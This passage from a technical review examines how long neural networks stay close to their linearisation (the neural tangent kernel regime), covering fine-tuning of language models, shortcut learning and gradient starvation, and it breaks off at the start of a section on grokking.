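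The full kernel is also too large to compute for most data sets. With 50,000 images and ten outputs it has 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries, so researchers compute it on a small sample of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the matrix depends on which training points they choose and how they parameterise the network, as well as on the weights.

Low drift indicates lazy training, but it doesn't prove that the hidden layers learned no useful features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can evolve even in the lazy regime, because tiny changes in many units add up, and tests this by training a two-layer ReLU network on a sample of text. Yang and Hu, however, found that word vectors don't evolve in the infinite-width kernel limit.

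### The gap in predictions

A more direct test is to train the network and its linearisation from the same starting weights, on the same batches, and compare their outputs. The size of the gap means little on its own, since it is always small at first and can vanish on the training examples once both models fit the labels. It is more informative to use new inputs and divide the gap by how far the network's outputs have moved:

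D(t) = ‖f(t) − f_lin(t)‖ / ‖f(t) − f(0)‖

where f(t) lists the network's outputs at time t and f_lin(t) lists the linearisation's.

A quicker version skips the second training run and evaluates the linearisation at the real network's final weights. This can give a very different result from training the linearisation separately. In Chizat and colleagues' two-weight model at α = 0.1, a separately trained linearisation reaches the target of 1 by moving its weights further than the network does. At the network's final weights, the linearisation gives only 0.46.

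### Linearised training from a checkpoint

Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearised it around its current weights, and then trained only the linear model. If the linear model ends with as low an error as the full network, the kernel at that epoch already contains the features the task needs.

This measurement compares errors, so it can miss differences between the functions. A close match is also easier at later checkpoints, because the network has already done most of the learning by then. And a linear model can do well without describing the network. When Fort and colleagues put the trained linear model's weights back into a wide residual network, the network's accuracy did not improve. Training had moved the weights to a region where the linear model no longer approximated the network.

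### Wide networks at low learning rates

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence for lasting agreement between a network and its linearisation. They trained a residual network and its linearisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using the square loss, momentum and batches of 8 images for both. The network had ten layers, each with 1,024 channels (parallel filter outputs). The two models' outputs on individual images agreed closely during training, as did their loss and accuracy curves.

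They found similar agreement in a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Here even individual weights followed the paths the linearisation predicted.

To measure how far the kernel drifts during training, researchers trained fully connected networks of different widths on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The kernel's change shrank almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the width, faster than the 1/√n their theorem guarantees. Randomly initialised kernels differ from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n, which is more than training changed them. This explains why a network's own starting kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width formula did.

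These experiments favoured the linearisation in several ways. Lee and colleagues chose learning rates low enough for training to be nearly continuous. The gap between the models grew as the data set increased from 32 to 4,096 examples, although widening the network could offset this. Their 1,024 channels were also a lot for a CIFAR-10 network, since the ResNet-20 that Fort and colleagues studied has between 16 and 64. Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the linearised regime, but their results are better evidence that such networks can exist than that they are common.

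### Networks made lazy on purpose

Chizat and colleagues compared lazy and ordinary training on the same task. In their first experiment, they trained a student network with 50 ReLU units to imitate a teacher with three, using 1,000 random 100-dimensional inputs. They varied τ, the standard deviation of the student's initial weights, while keeping its initial output at zero. The test loss rose with τ and then levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model. The gap between small and large τ remained even when training was stopped at the best moment, so overfitting late in training did not cause it.

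In a version with two-dimensional inputs, the units turned towards the teacher's three directions at τ = 0.1 but barely moved at τ = 2. Training loss was near zero in both cases, so you can't tell from a low training loss whether a network was lazy.

For the second experiment they trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the output scale α set to values from 1 to 10 million. They tracked the share of ReLU units that were active on the same inputs before and after training, which is close to 100% in a linearised network. Test accuracy dropped as α increased and then reached a plateau. Extra width might have helped the lazy networks, so they also gave VGG-11 eight times as many channels and ResNet-18 seven times as many:

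| Network | Training accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, ordinary | Training accuracy, linearised | Test accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks had enough weights to fit every training image but fell far short. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's eigenvalues are so unequal that gradient descent learns many patterns extremely slowly. The low test accuracies may therefore partly reflect unfinished training. They cite a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. Even so, a network that fits 99.9% of its training images is clearly not following a linearisation that fits only 61%.

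The widened networks had up to 4,096 and 3,584 channels in a layer, more than the 1,024 in Lee and colleagues' residual network, so great width alone doesn't keep a network near its linearisation. The two groups also used different architectures, losses and learning rates, so comparing their results doesn't show which of these mattered most.

### The first epochs of ordinary training

Fort and colleagues studied networks trained in the usual way, mainly ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using momentum and a learning rate of 0.1. The kernel changed rapidly at first, then slowed to a steady, nonzero rate of change. The same happened when they never lowered the learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule didn't cause the slowdown.

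They call the early period chaotic because small random differences in it have lasting effects. To test for this, they trained two copies of a partly trained network on different random batches, then measured the error at points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. When they made the copies very early, the error was much higher in the middle of the line than at its ends, so the copies had settled in separate regions of low loss. When they made the copies a few epochs later, there was no such barrier. As they made the copies later, the barrier shrank in step with the kernel's velocity.

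The paper's abstract gives the length of this period as two to three epochs, but in the main text the barrier falls close to zero within two to five. In the appendix, the barrier disappears after about one epoch in some experiments, the kernel and activation patterns change quickly until about epoch five, and one passage gives around ten epochs for all the networks. These figures range from one to ten epochs, depending on the network and the measure. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 is 391 steps, so even two to three epochs are roughly 800 to 1,200 steps.

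Training linearised models from checkpoints showed how much the kernel had improved in this time. A linear model started at epoch three or four ended with at most a third of the error of one started at initialisation. One started between epochs 30 and 90 matched the full network trained for 200 epochs, which is where the figure of 15% to 45% of training time comes from. The kernel was still changing then, but further changes did little to reduce the error.

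The full network's higher learning rate could have caused the difference, since linearised training used a rate of 0.001. Fort and colleagues therefore also continued the full network from each checkpoint at 0.001. At this rate, the full network still did better than its linearisation from checkpoints in the first few epochs, but not from later ones. So the low rate made the linear description accurate only for the later part of training.

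A weakness of this comparison is that the linear model trained for another 200 epochs, while the full network trained until it converged, for up to 1,000. The full network's longer training may explain some of its early advantage, though Fort and colleagues chose the linear model's stopping point to minimise its test error. When they added second-order terms to the expansion of a ResNet-20, the error fell but still depended on the starting epoch in much the same way.

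The results are evidence against the claim that ordinary networks follow the linearisation around their starting weights. They are compatible with such networks being roughly linear around the weights they reach after a few epochs, if the learning rate is low. Lewkowycz and colleagues found something similar after a catapult. But with this later linearisation, a researcher can no longer calculate the order of learning before training begins.

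### What the answer depends on

In the teacher-student task, a student whose output was scaled by 1/√m, where m is the number of units, became lazier and had a higher test loss as it was widened. With 1/m scaling, the test loss stayed near zero at large widths.

**Learning rate.** Hu and colleagues' small networks matched a linear model for 1,000 steps, but the learning rate was so low that these were equivalent to about five steps at the largest stable rate. A linear phase that short ends well within the first epoch of ordinary training, so it doesn't conflict with Fort and colleagues' results.

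**Initial scale.** Chizat and colleagues moved a network of fixed size in and out of the lazy regime by changing only τ, the scale of its initial weights. Whether a network is lazy therefore depends on its starting weights as well as its size.

The tangent-kernel papers usually multiply each layer's weights by a fixed factor that depends on the width. Standard networks omit this factor and start with smaller weights instead. Lee and colleagues show that the two parameterisations train identically if each layer's learning rate is adjusted to match, and that the linearisation results hold for both. Switching between them therefore doesn't change whether a wide network is lazy, but switching to the maximal-update scaling does.

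The late divergence that Lee and colleagues saw under cross-entropy loss began later in wider networks. A network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units still behaved much like its linearisation on 50,000 handwritten digits.

### Share of time and share of loss

Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these results because networks learn unevenly over time. A classifier with ten classes starts with a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. Suppose the loss fell to 1.0 in the first three of 200 epochs, and the linear description held only for those three. It would then cover just 1.5% of the training time, but the loss would have fallen by 57% in that period.

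Chizat and colleagues' two-weight model can be used to compare the measures exactly. In this table, training ends when the output reaches 0.99.

| Output scale α | Share of time before the kernel grows by 10% | Share of loss removed by then | Share of loss removed when D reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | over 99.9% | D never reaches 10% |
| 3 | 9% | 51% | D never reaches 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 19% | 45% |
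| 0.1 | 1.5% | 2% | 5% |

At α = 3, the kernel has grown by 10% after only 9% of the training time, but the loss has already halved by then. The kernel eventually grows by a third, yet the relative gap between the network and its linearisation never exceeds 7%. The linear description therefore appears to fail early if we track only the kernel, but to hold to the end if we track the predictions. At α = 0.1, it appears to fail early by every measure.

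Published results for real networks allow only rough comparisons. Lee and colleagues' residual network stayed close to its linearisation while it removed most of its loss. Fort and colleagues report the length of the transient in epochs, so their headline figures don't show how much of the loss disappears during it. Chizat and colleagues' accuracies roughly indicate how much a linearisation can achieve. Measured from the 10% accuracy of guessing, the linearised VGG-11 made 65% of the ordinary network's gain in test accuracy, and the linearised ResNet-18 made 58%. But these figures come from the linearised networks' final accuracies, and the ordinary networks may have left their linearisations long before reaching those accuracies.

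*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the strength of the non-linear terms depends on the number of dimensions. For some scalings, the kernel becomes constant as the dimension grows, while for the others it changes on the same timescale as the loss. In the second case, a substantial share of the loss may disappear before the linearisation fails, but that share doesn't approach 100% as the model grows.

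### Transformers

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer through 800 epochs of training. The difference between this kernel and a fixed reference kernel dropped sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. Plots of the kernel matrix looked the same from epoch 219 onwards.

The paper presents this as evidence that the kernel stabilises quickly. But the kernel moved away from its starting value during the first 6% of training, much as it did in Fort and colleagues' image networks, so the result isn't evidence of lazy training. The later stability is also uncertain, because the measurements used only ten inputs and slow changes can be hard to see in a plot. Fort and colleagues found a steady late drift that they would have missed if they had looked for sudden changes in the matrix.

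Few such measurements exist for large language models in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Most of the recent evidence on language models comes from fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task.

### Fine-tuning

A network's linearisation should hold for longer in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because fine-tuning starts from trained weights. The kernel has changed during pretraining and may contain the features that the new task needs. The network's outputs may also start near their targets, which would reduce κ, the ratio that Chizat and colleagues use to predict lazy training.

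Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turn the second reason into a theorem. They assume that a pretrained model's initial error on the new task vanishes as the model's width goes to infinity. Under some further technical conditions, fine-tuning then follows the linearisation with a fixed kernel. The assumption is plausible only if the new task resembles pretraining. For a model trained to fill in missing words, classifying a film review resembles pretraining if the researcher appends "It was" and a blank to the review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". If the researcher instead adds a new, randomly initialised output layer, the initial error doesn't vanish and the theorem doesn't apply.

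They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. For each task they drew five different training sets. They checked three things:

- whether a kernel model built from the pretrained weights reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance;
- whether the linearisation, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning;
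- whether the average relative difference between the kernels before and after was below 2.

The kernel model consistently passed the first test on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning passed all three on eight. On one set of film reviews with 16 examples per class, the kernel model reached 88.3% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On classifying questions by type, they reached 56.0% and 80.3%. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which Malladi and colleagues think told the model too little about the task. Without a prompt, the kernel model fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3.

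The learning rate also mattered. On a news-classification task, the kernel model did well, but fine-tuning with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's step, did not follow the linearisation. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the task could be solved at a very low learning rate, but they had chosen a higher one in their search for the best accuracy.

The thresholds are lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand. In the two-weight model, the linearisation evaluated at the final weights recovers half the output as long as the kernel grows less than ninefold. An average relative difference of 2 allows every kernel entry to nearly triple. A model could therefore pass both tests without being lazy in the strict sense. The training sets were also tiny, and Lee and colleagues found that the gap grows with the amount of data. The results support the view that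 some fine-tuning is roughly linear, especially with few examples and a suitable prompt.

Later work sometimes assumes more than this. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the linearisation as the basis of a method for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and cites earlier experiments to support using it with pretrained language models. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) are more careful. They note that Malladi and colleagues' results include cases where the linearisation fails, and propose keeping training close to it with the kind of penalty that Plenk and colleagues studied, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ now denotes the pretrained weights.

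For the square loss, they prove that the weights then satisfy

‖θ(t) − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f(0) − y‖ · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where Lip(f) bounds the slopes near θ₀ and y lists the targets. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes t and the bound grows without limit. With it, the distance can never exceed 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f(0) − y‖ / λ. Their bound on the gap in outputs is weaker. It keeps growing in proportion to training time however large λ is, so it doesn't guarantee close agreement over a long run. A large λ can also hold the model so near its pretrained weights that it learns the new task badly. Their result therefore describes a way of making fine-tuning more linear, and doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is linear already.

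The type of fine-tuning may matter too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training makes correct ones more likely. The researchers computed the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on 256 inputs before and after training. Reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changed it more. They conclude that reinforcement learning is lazy in this setting.

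That conclusion is plausible but needs a further check. A kernel also stays nearly constant if training hardly changes the model's behaviour, so the kernel's drift should be compared with the change in the outputs. Evaluating the linearisation at the final weights would show whether it accounts for the improvement. The measurement also covered only some of the model's layers.

### A test for a particular network

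The most informative measurement for a given network is the relative gap D on new inputs, plotted against the share of the training loss removed. The experimenter trains the network and its linearisation from the same weights, with the same batches and learning rate. If the linearisation diverges at that rate and the network doesn't, that alone shows the network isn't lazy. If D stays below about 10% until nearly all of the loss is gone, the lazy account holds for that network. If D passes 10% when only a few per cent of the loss is gone, the starting kernel explains little of what the network learned, even if the agreement lasted for hundreds of steps.

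This test is feasible for fairly large models, because running a linearisation takes only a few times as much compute as running the network and doesn't require the full kernel matrix. Measuring kernel drift on the same inputs would help explain a large gap, and repeating the test from later checkpoints would show whether a linear description becomes accurate after the first few epochs.

An experimenter studying shortcuts should compute D separately for the conflicting examples, those in which the background doesn't match the bird. These make up only about 5% of the training images in Waterbirds, so a linearisation could match the network almost perfectly on average and still be wrong about most of them.

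## Why shortcuts are learned first, and the case that they stay

A network that stops behaving like its linearisation within a few epochs may already have learned a shortcut by then. Whatever explains why it learned the shortcut quickly need not explain why the shortcut persists, if it does.

### Clusters of unequal size

Lim and colleagues study a linear network, whose infinite-width tangent kernel is proportional to x · x′. The inputs form clusters. Cluster k holds a share πₖ of the examples, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. Large clusters represent examples that contain the shortcut, such as waterbirds on water, and small clusters represent the conflicting examples. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it uses the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are functions of x, instead of eigenvectors.

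Their Proposition 3.1 states that every eigenfunction is a weighted sum v · x, where v is a vector of length 1, with eigenvalue

λ = Σₖ πₖσₖ² + Σₖ πₖ(μₖ · v)².

The first term is the same for every eigenfunction. The second is larger for directions that point towards large clusters, so a network with this fixed kernel learns those directions first.

Proposition 3.2 gives the weights after training has converged under the square loss. If each cluster has the label 1 or −1 and the means are perpendicular, the weight along the mean of cluster k has size

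wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

where σ² is the average within-cluster variance. This weight also grows with the cluster's share.

Take two clusters whose means are perpendicular and have length 1, with shares of 0.95 and 0.05. The formulas give:

| Within-cluster variance | Eigenvalues | Ratio of learning speeds | Final weights | Ratio of final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 and 1.05 | 1.9 | 0.49 and 0.05 | 10 |
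| 0.01 | 0.96 and 0.06 | 16 | 0.99 and 0.83 | 1.2 |

With a variance of 1, the network learns the larger cluster's feature only 1.9 times as fast as the smaller cluster's, but ends with about 10 times as much weight on it. With a variance of 0.01, it learns the larger cluster's feature 16 times as fast, yet the two final weights are nearly equal. Being learned first is therefore different from being kept, since lowering the variance here increases the feature's advantage in learning speed but reduces its advantage in final weight.

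Variance adds the same amount to both eigenvalues, which brings the two learning speeds closer together. It also means that a weight along any direction adds error, because the weight passes the noise in every example through to the output. The benefit outweighs this error for a direction that helps with 95% of the examples, but mostly not for one that helps with 5%.

Proposition 3.1's result about speed requires a fixed kernel, but Proposition 3.2 doesn't, as Lim and colleagues note, because it describes the best linear function, which any linear network reaches if training succeeds. The large final weight minimises the training loss, so it isn't a failure of training. However, a ReLU network isn't restricted to linear functions and may find a better solution.

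### A fixed kernel can still drop a shortcut

If the cluster means are perpendicular, the small cluster contains no trace of the larger cluster's feature, so the model leaves out the conflict. A model closer to Waterbirds has two input coordinates, both with added noise. The bird coordinate is 1 or −1 and always matches the label. The background coordinate is 2 or −2 and matches the label in 95% of examples. If a linear network starts at zero, its first step is proportional to the average of label times input, which is 1.8 for the background and 1 for the bird. After each value is multiplied by the size of its coordinate, the background contributes 3.6 times as much to the output as the bird does.

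If the noise has variance 1, the background still contributes about twice as much as the bird at the end of training. The network classifies 98% of the matching examples correctly and 23% of the conflicting ones. If the variance is 0.01, the background contributes only 0.04 to the final output and the bird 0.95, so the network gets nearly every example right. During training, the weight on the background rises to 0.33 and then falls to 0.02.

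Because the kernel is fixed, every eigenvector component of the error only shrinks. But the top eigenvector combines the background with some of the bird, and the other, which the network learns 29 times more slowly, subtracts background and adds bird. A lazy network can therefore unlearn a shortcut even though no component of its error grows. The kernel account explains why the shortcut is learned first much better than it supports the claim that the shortcut stays.

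Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report a similar effect of noise in a trained network in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. The task was to separate low digits from high ones on Colored-MNIST, with the digits' colour as the shortcut. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, although the noise carried no information about the label. They explain this with a game-theoretic model that assumes separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut. The variance term in Proposition 3.2 may be a simpler explanation.

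### Tests on ReLU networks and ResNet-18

Lim and colleagues tested the role of variance by training a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in the plane. The boundary between the classes tilted in favour of the larger clusters when the clusters were spread out, but only their positions affected it when they were tight. They also mapped which pixels each kernel feature depended on in a small convolutional network. On Waterbirds, the features with large eigenvalues depended on the background.

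For larger networks they measured availability,

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where g is a list of labels and K is the kernel matrix on 500 training images. A is high when the labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors. In a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the "shortcut label" for Waterbirds had higher availability than the true label.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shortcut label depends on the bird as well as the background. The researchers chose it by inspecting the network's predictions, and it marks an image as a waterbird only if the image shows a waterbird on water. It therefore differs from the true label only on waterbirds on land, of which the training set has 56. A sample of 500 images would contain about six. The difference in availability after 1,000 steps was 0.018 under the square loss, with a spread of 0.008 across runs.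 Under cross-entropy it was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045. The network's final test predictions agreed with the shortcut label about 83% of the time and with the true label about 82%.

Lim and colleagues trained a network from random weights on images with the birds shrunk by 40%, and used the background itself as a label. The network first predicted "landbird" for every image, the constant solution that Rubruck and colleagues describe. The background label had lower availability than the true label, and the network learned it more slowly at first. Yet the final predictions matched the background better than the bird, so a shortcut can dominate in the end without being learned first.

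Pretraining can also change which feature is learned first. On photographs of dogs and cats in which 95% of the cats were dark, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied mainly on the animal. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the kernel already favoured the core feature when training on the new photographs began.

On Colored-MNIST, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network matched the colour better than the digit, but only early in training. The network's final test accuracy was about 92%, compared with over 98% on ordinary MNIST, so the colour still lowered accuracy after it had stopped dominating the predictions.

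### Whether the linear classifier is retained

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a network retains the linear classifier it learns first. Their performance correlation can also be written as

μ = I(L; Y) − I(L; Y | F)

where L, F and Y are again the linear classifier's prediction, the network's prediction and the label. The plateau that μ reached after the linear phase was close to I(L; Y), and it lasted until the network fitted the whole training set. At that level, the linear classifier has no information about the label that the network's prediction lacks.

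But a network can produce this result without still using the linear function. If it had replaced the function with a perfect rule, F would equal Y, the last term would be zero, and μ would equal I(L; Y). By this measure, a network that recognised every bird in Waterbirds would appear to still rely on the background. The plateau shows that networks keep the accuracy they gained early, but testing whether they also keep the rule that produced it requires examples where that rule and the correct label disagree.

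They also prove that a linear classifier trained with the square loss can retain a shortcut. Each input has a shared coordinate, which matches the label except in a fraction p of cases, and one private coordinate equal to 1. There are so few examples that almost no two have the same private coordinate. The trained classifier fits every example, including the exceptions, while its weight on the shared coordinate approaches 1 − 2p and its accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p.

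With 100 examples, p = 0.05 and all weights starting at zero, the shared coordinate ends with a weight of 0.89. The private coordinate of an ordinary example adds the missing 0.11, and that of an exception adds 1.89 to outweigh the shared one. A new example's private coordinate was absent from training, so only the shared coordinate affects the prediction, and the classifier gets every new exception wrong. A network trained on Waterbirds could memorise its conflicting images in the same way.

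Two properties of the theorem limit what we can conclude about shortcuts. The shared weight ends near 1 − 2p from almost any starting value, so learning the shared feature early makes no difference to the result. The data also contain no core feature, and memorisation preserves a shortcut only if the core feature is weak or missing. If we add a core coordinate of size 1 to the example above, the weight on the shared coordinate ends at 0.04 and the core coordinate contributes 0.95 to the output. If the core coordinate has size 0.1, the shared weight ends at 0.74 and the core contributes only 0.17, so new exceptions are still misclassified.

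Another experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that the starting point matters more in a nonlinear network. They continued training two networks that each got 88% of the training examples right. One had been through 100 ordinary training steps, and the other had first been fitted to extra, randomly labelled points. With further training, the second network fit all the data, but its accuracy on new examples didn't improve. So a bad early solution can last, although this one was deliberately complicated and shortcuts are usually simple.

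### Gradient starvation

Under the cross-entropy loss, the size of an example's gradient is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the output in favour of the correct label. It falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 at m = 5. A shortcut that classifies an example correctly and confidently therefore removes most of the gradient the network could use to learn anything else from that example.

Suppose every example has a shortcut coordinate of size 2 and a core coordinate of size 1, both matching the label, and a linear model starts at zero. After 100 units of time at a learning rate of 1, the core coordinate contributes 1.24 to the output. Without the shortcut, it would contribute 4.57.

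*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features of unequal strength. They hold the tangent kernel fixed and define the features as its main directions. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained model's response to j. A small penalty on the weights keeps the trained solution finite.

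They prove that starvation occurs between two features when the stronger one is slightly coupled to the weaker one. In the simplest case, with two examples, the stronger feature has a weight close to 1 in the first and a small positive weight δ in the second, so it points to the correct label in both. If we reverse the sign of δ, the stronger feature points to the wrong label in the second example. For small δ, strengthening that feature then increases the response to the weaker one instead of reducing it, because the weaker feature has to offset the stronger one's push toward the wrong label.

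Their demonstration with a ReLU network of 500 hidden units is consistent with this. A straight line could separate the two classes of points in the plane, though only by a narrow gap, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this. But when the points were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, the same network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates.

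Conflicting examples have the same effect as that shift. Suppose the background gives the matching 95% of images an output of 5 in favour of the correct label. These images contribute 0.0064 to the average gradient. Each misclassified image has a gradient above 0.5, so if the network misclassifies all of the conflicting 5%, they contribute more than 0.025, about four times as much. Gradient starvation is a good explanation of why a shortcut persists when it fits every training example. When the shortcut doesn't fit them all, the conflicting images still push the network to learn something else, although it may just memorise those images.

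The preference for shortcuts also does not depend entirely on starvation under cross-entropy. Lim and colleagues considered a penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues designed to prevent starvation. In a linear network, as the penalty becomes very strong, the boundary between the classes approaches the one that the square loss produces, which still favours the larger cluster (Proposition 3.2).

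### Extreme simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks use anything beyond the simplest available feature. In one artificial data set, a single coordinate separated the classes linearly, while along each of several other coordinates the classes alternated in five strips. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they randomised some of the coordinates and measured the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance).

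Randomising the simple coordinate reduced the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the complex ones left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, and adding more complex features didn't help. The networks had learned only the linear feature, although the others were also predictive.

This is strong evidence that shortcuts persist, and it doesn't depend on a fixed kernel. But an AUC of 1.0 from the simple coordinate alone implies that the shortcut worked on essentially every example. Nothing in the training data penalised the networks for ignoring the other features, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle conflicting examples.

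How researchers define a feature also matters. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data, in which features are easier to define. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias there.

### Feature learning and easy examples

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, found that feature learning strengthens the preference for shortcuts early in training, although it might have been expected to weaken it by letting the kernel adapt to the core feature. They trained copies of the same network with different output scales, where a scale of 1 is ordinary training and a scale of 100 keeps the network close to its linearisation. Ordinary training is faster overall, so they compared the copies at equal progress instead of equal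 time.

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of network learned typical images before unusual ones, but the gap was wider in ordinary training. The researchers then gave 15% of the training images random labels. Both networks at first learned only the correctly labelled images. The nearly linear network started memorising the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images fell to 1.5, and the ordinary network started later, at 1.25. This delay is useful when the difficult examples are mislabelled, but in Waterbirds they are the conflicting examples, so the network takes longer to learn from the most informative images.

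They observed this on Waterbirds, with a pretrained ResNet-18, and on CelebA, where the task was to identify blond hair and the shortcut was gender. When the networks were equally accurate on examples that matched the shortcut, the nearly linear networks were more accurate on the rest. The differences largely disappeared later in training, and on Waterbirds the feature-learning networks finished slightly ahead.

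A small model from George and colleagues explains the early difference. In it, each coefficient of a linear function is half the square of a weight. As in the earlier network with two small weights, learning speeds up as a coefficient grows in the full model, but not in its linearisation. Suppose two patterns have equal targets and starting coefficients of 0.0001, and one has twice the eigenvalue of the other. When the pattern with the larger eigenvalue is half learned, the linearisation has learned 29% of the other pattern, while the full model has learned 1%.

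Both versions of this model end at the same solution. So, at least in this model, feature learning strengthens the early preference for shortcuts without making them more permanent. The image experiments suggest the same.

### Conflicting examples and a moving kernel

The arguments for persistence rest on different assumptions:

| Argument | Needs a fixed kernel? | Shortcut fits every training example? |
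|---|---|---|
| Larger clusters have larger final weights | No, but the function must be linear in the input | No |
| A linear classifier retains the shared feature | Yes, because the model is linear in its weights | No, but the data contain no core feature |
| Gradient starvation theorem | Yes | Yes, in the case proved |
| Extreme simplicity bias | No | Yes |

None of them covers the case closest to practice, in which a nonlinear network learns its own features and some examples contradict the shortcut. Recent theory has often simplified that case by assuming that the network handles the core and shortcut features separately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a fixed kernel and splits the output into a core part and a shortcut part that share no weights, so the kernel is the sum of two separate kernels. The two features can then be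 analysed independently, but this leaves out any competition between them for the same hidden units.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoid both simplifications. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, known as XOR, is the core feature, and it has no linear part. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a fraction λ of examples. They train both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, with fresh data at every step.

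They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. In a very short opening phase, the sign of each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to agree with the sign of its output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other. Growth slows once the network classifies the matching examples by a wide margin, and by then the gradient for the XOR rule has become very small. This resembles gradient starvation, but in a network whose features change. As d grows, accuracy at the end of the training period approaches 100% on matching examples and zero on conflicting ones, even when the data would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

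However, the result about suppression requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so conflicting examples become a vanishing share of the data. The analysis of early growth also holds for a constant λ. As with the kernel account, the proof that the shortcut comes first is more general than the proof that it prevents the network from learning the core feature. The suppression result also covers only a limited training period, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

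LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence for the case where the share of conflicting examples is constant. Their network eventually learned the XOR rule but kept the shortcut in its weights, and its units divided into one group for each. Such a network can still classify conflicting examples correctly if the XOR group contributes more to the output than the shortcut group.

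## The case that early solutions are later replaced

Networks sometimes fit their training data one way and later switch to another, with no change to the data. The best-studied example is grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. This delay lets researchers examine the early and late solutions separately. Several groups have linked the switch to the end of lazy training.

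### Modular addition

The standard task is modular addition, in which a network is given two whole numbers a and b below p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97 there are 9,409 possible pairs. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on 40% of these pairs. It got every training pair right within about a million steps, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near chance (about 1%). After roughly ten times as many steps, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to 100%.

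Early in training, the network had in effect memorised a table of answers. It received each number as a list of 97 entries, all 0 except for a single 1, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. By late in training, it had learned a rule that also worked for pairs it was not trained on.

### From a nearly fixed kernel to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the early solution is the one a fixed-kernel model would find. They argue that a network groks if its initial kernel is poorly suited to the task, it starts out lazy, and there is enough data to learn the task with better features but not with the initial ones.

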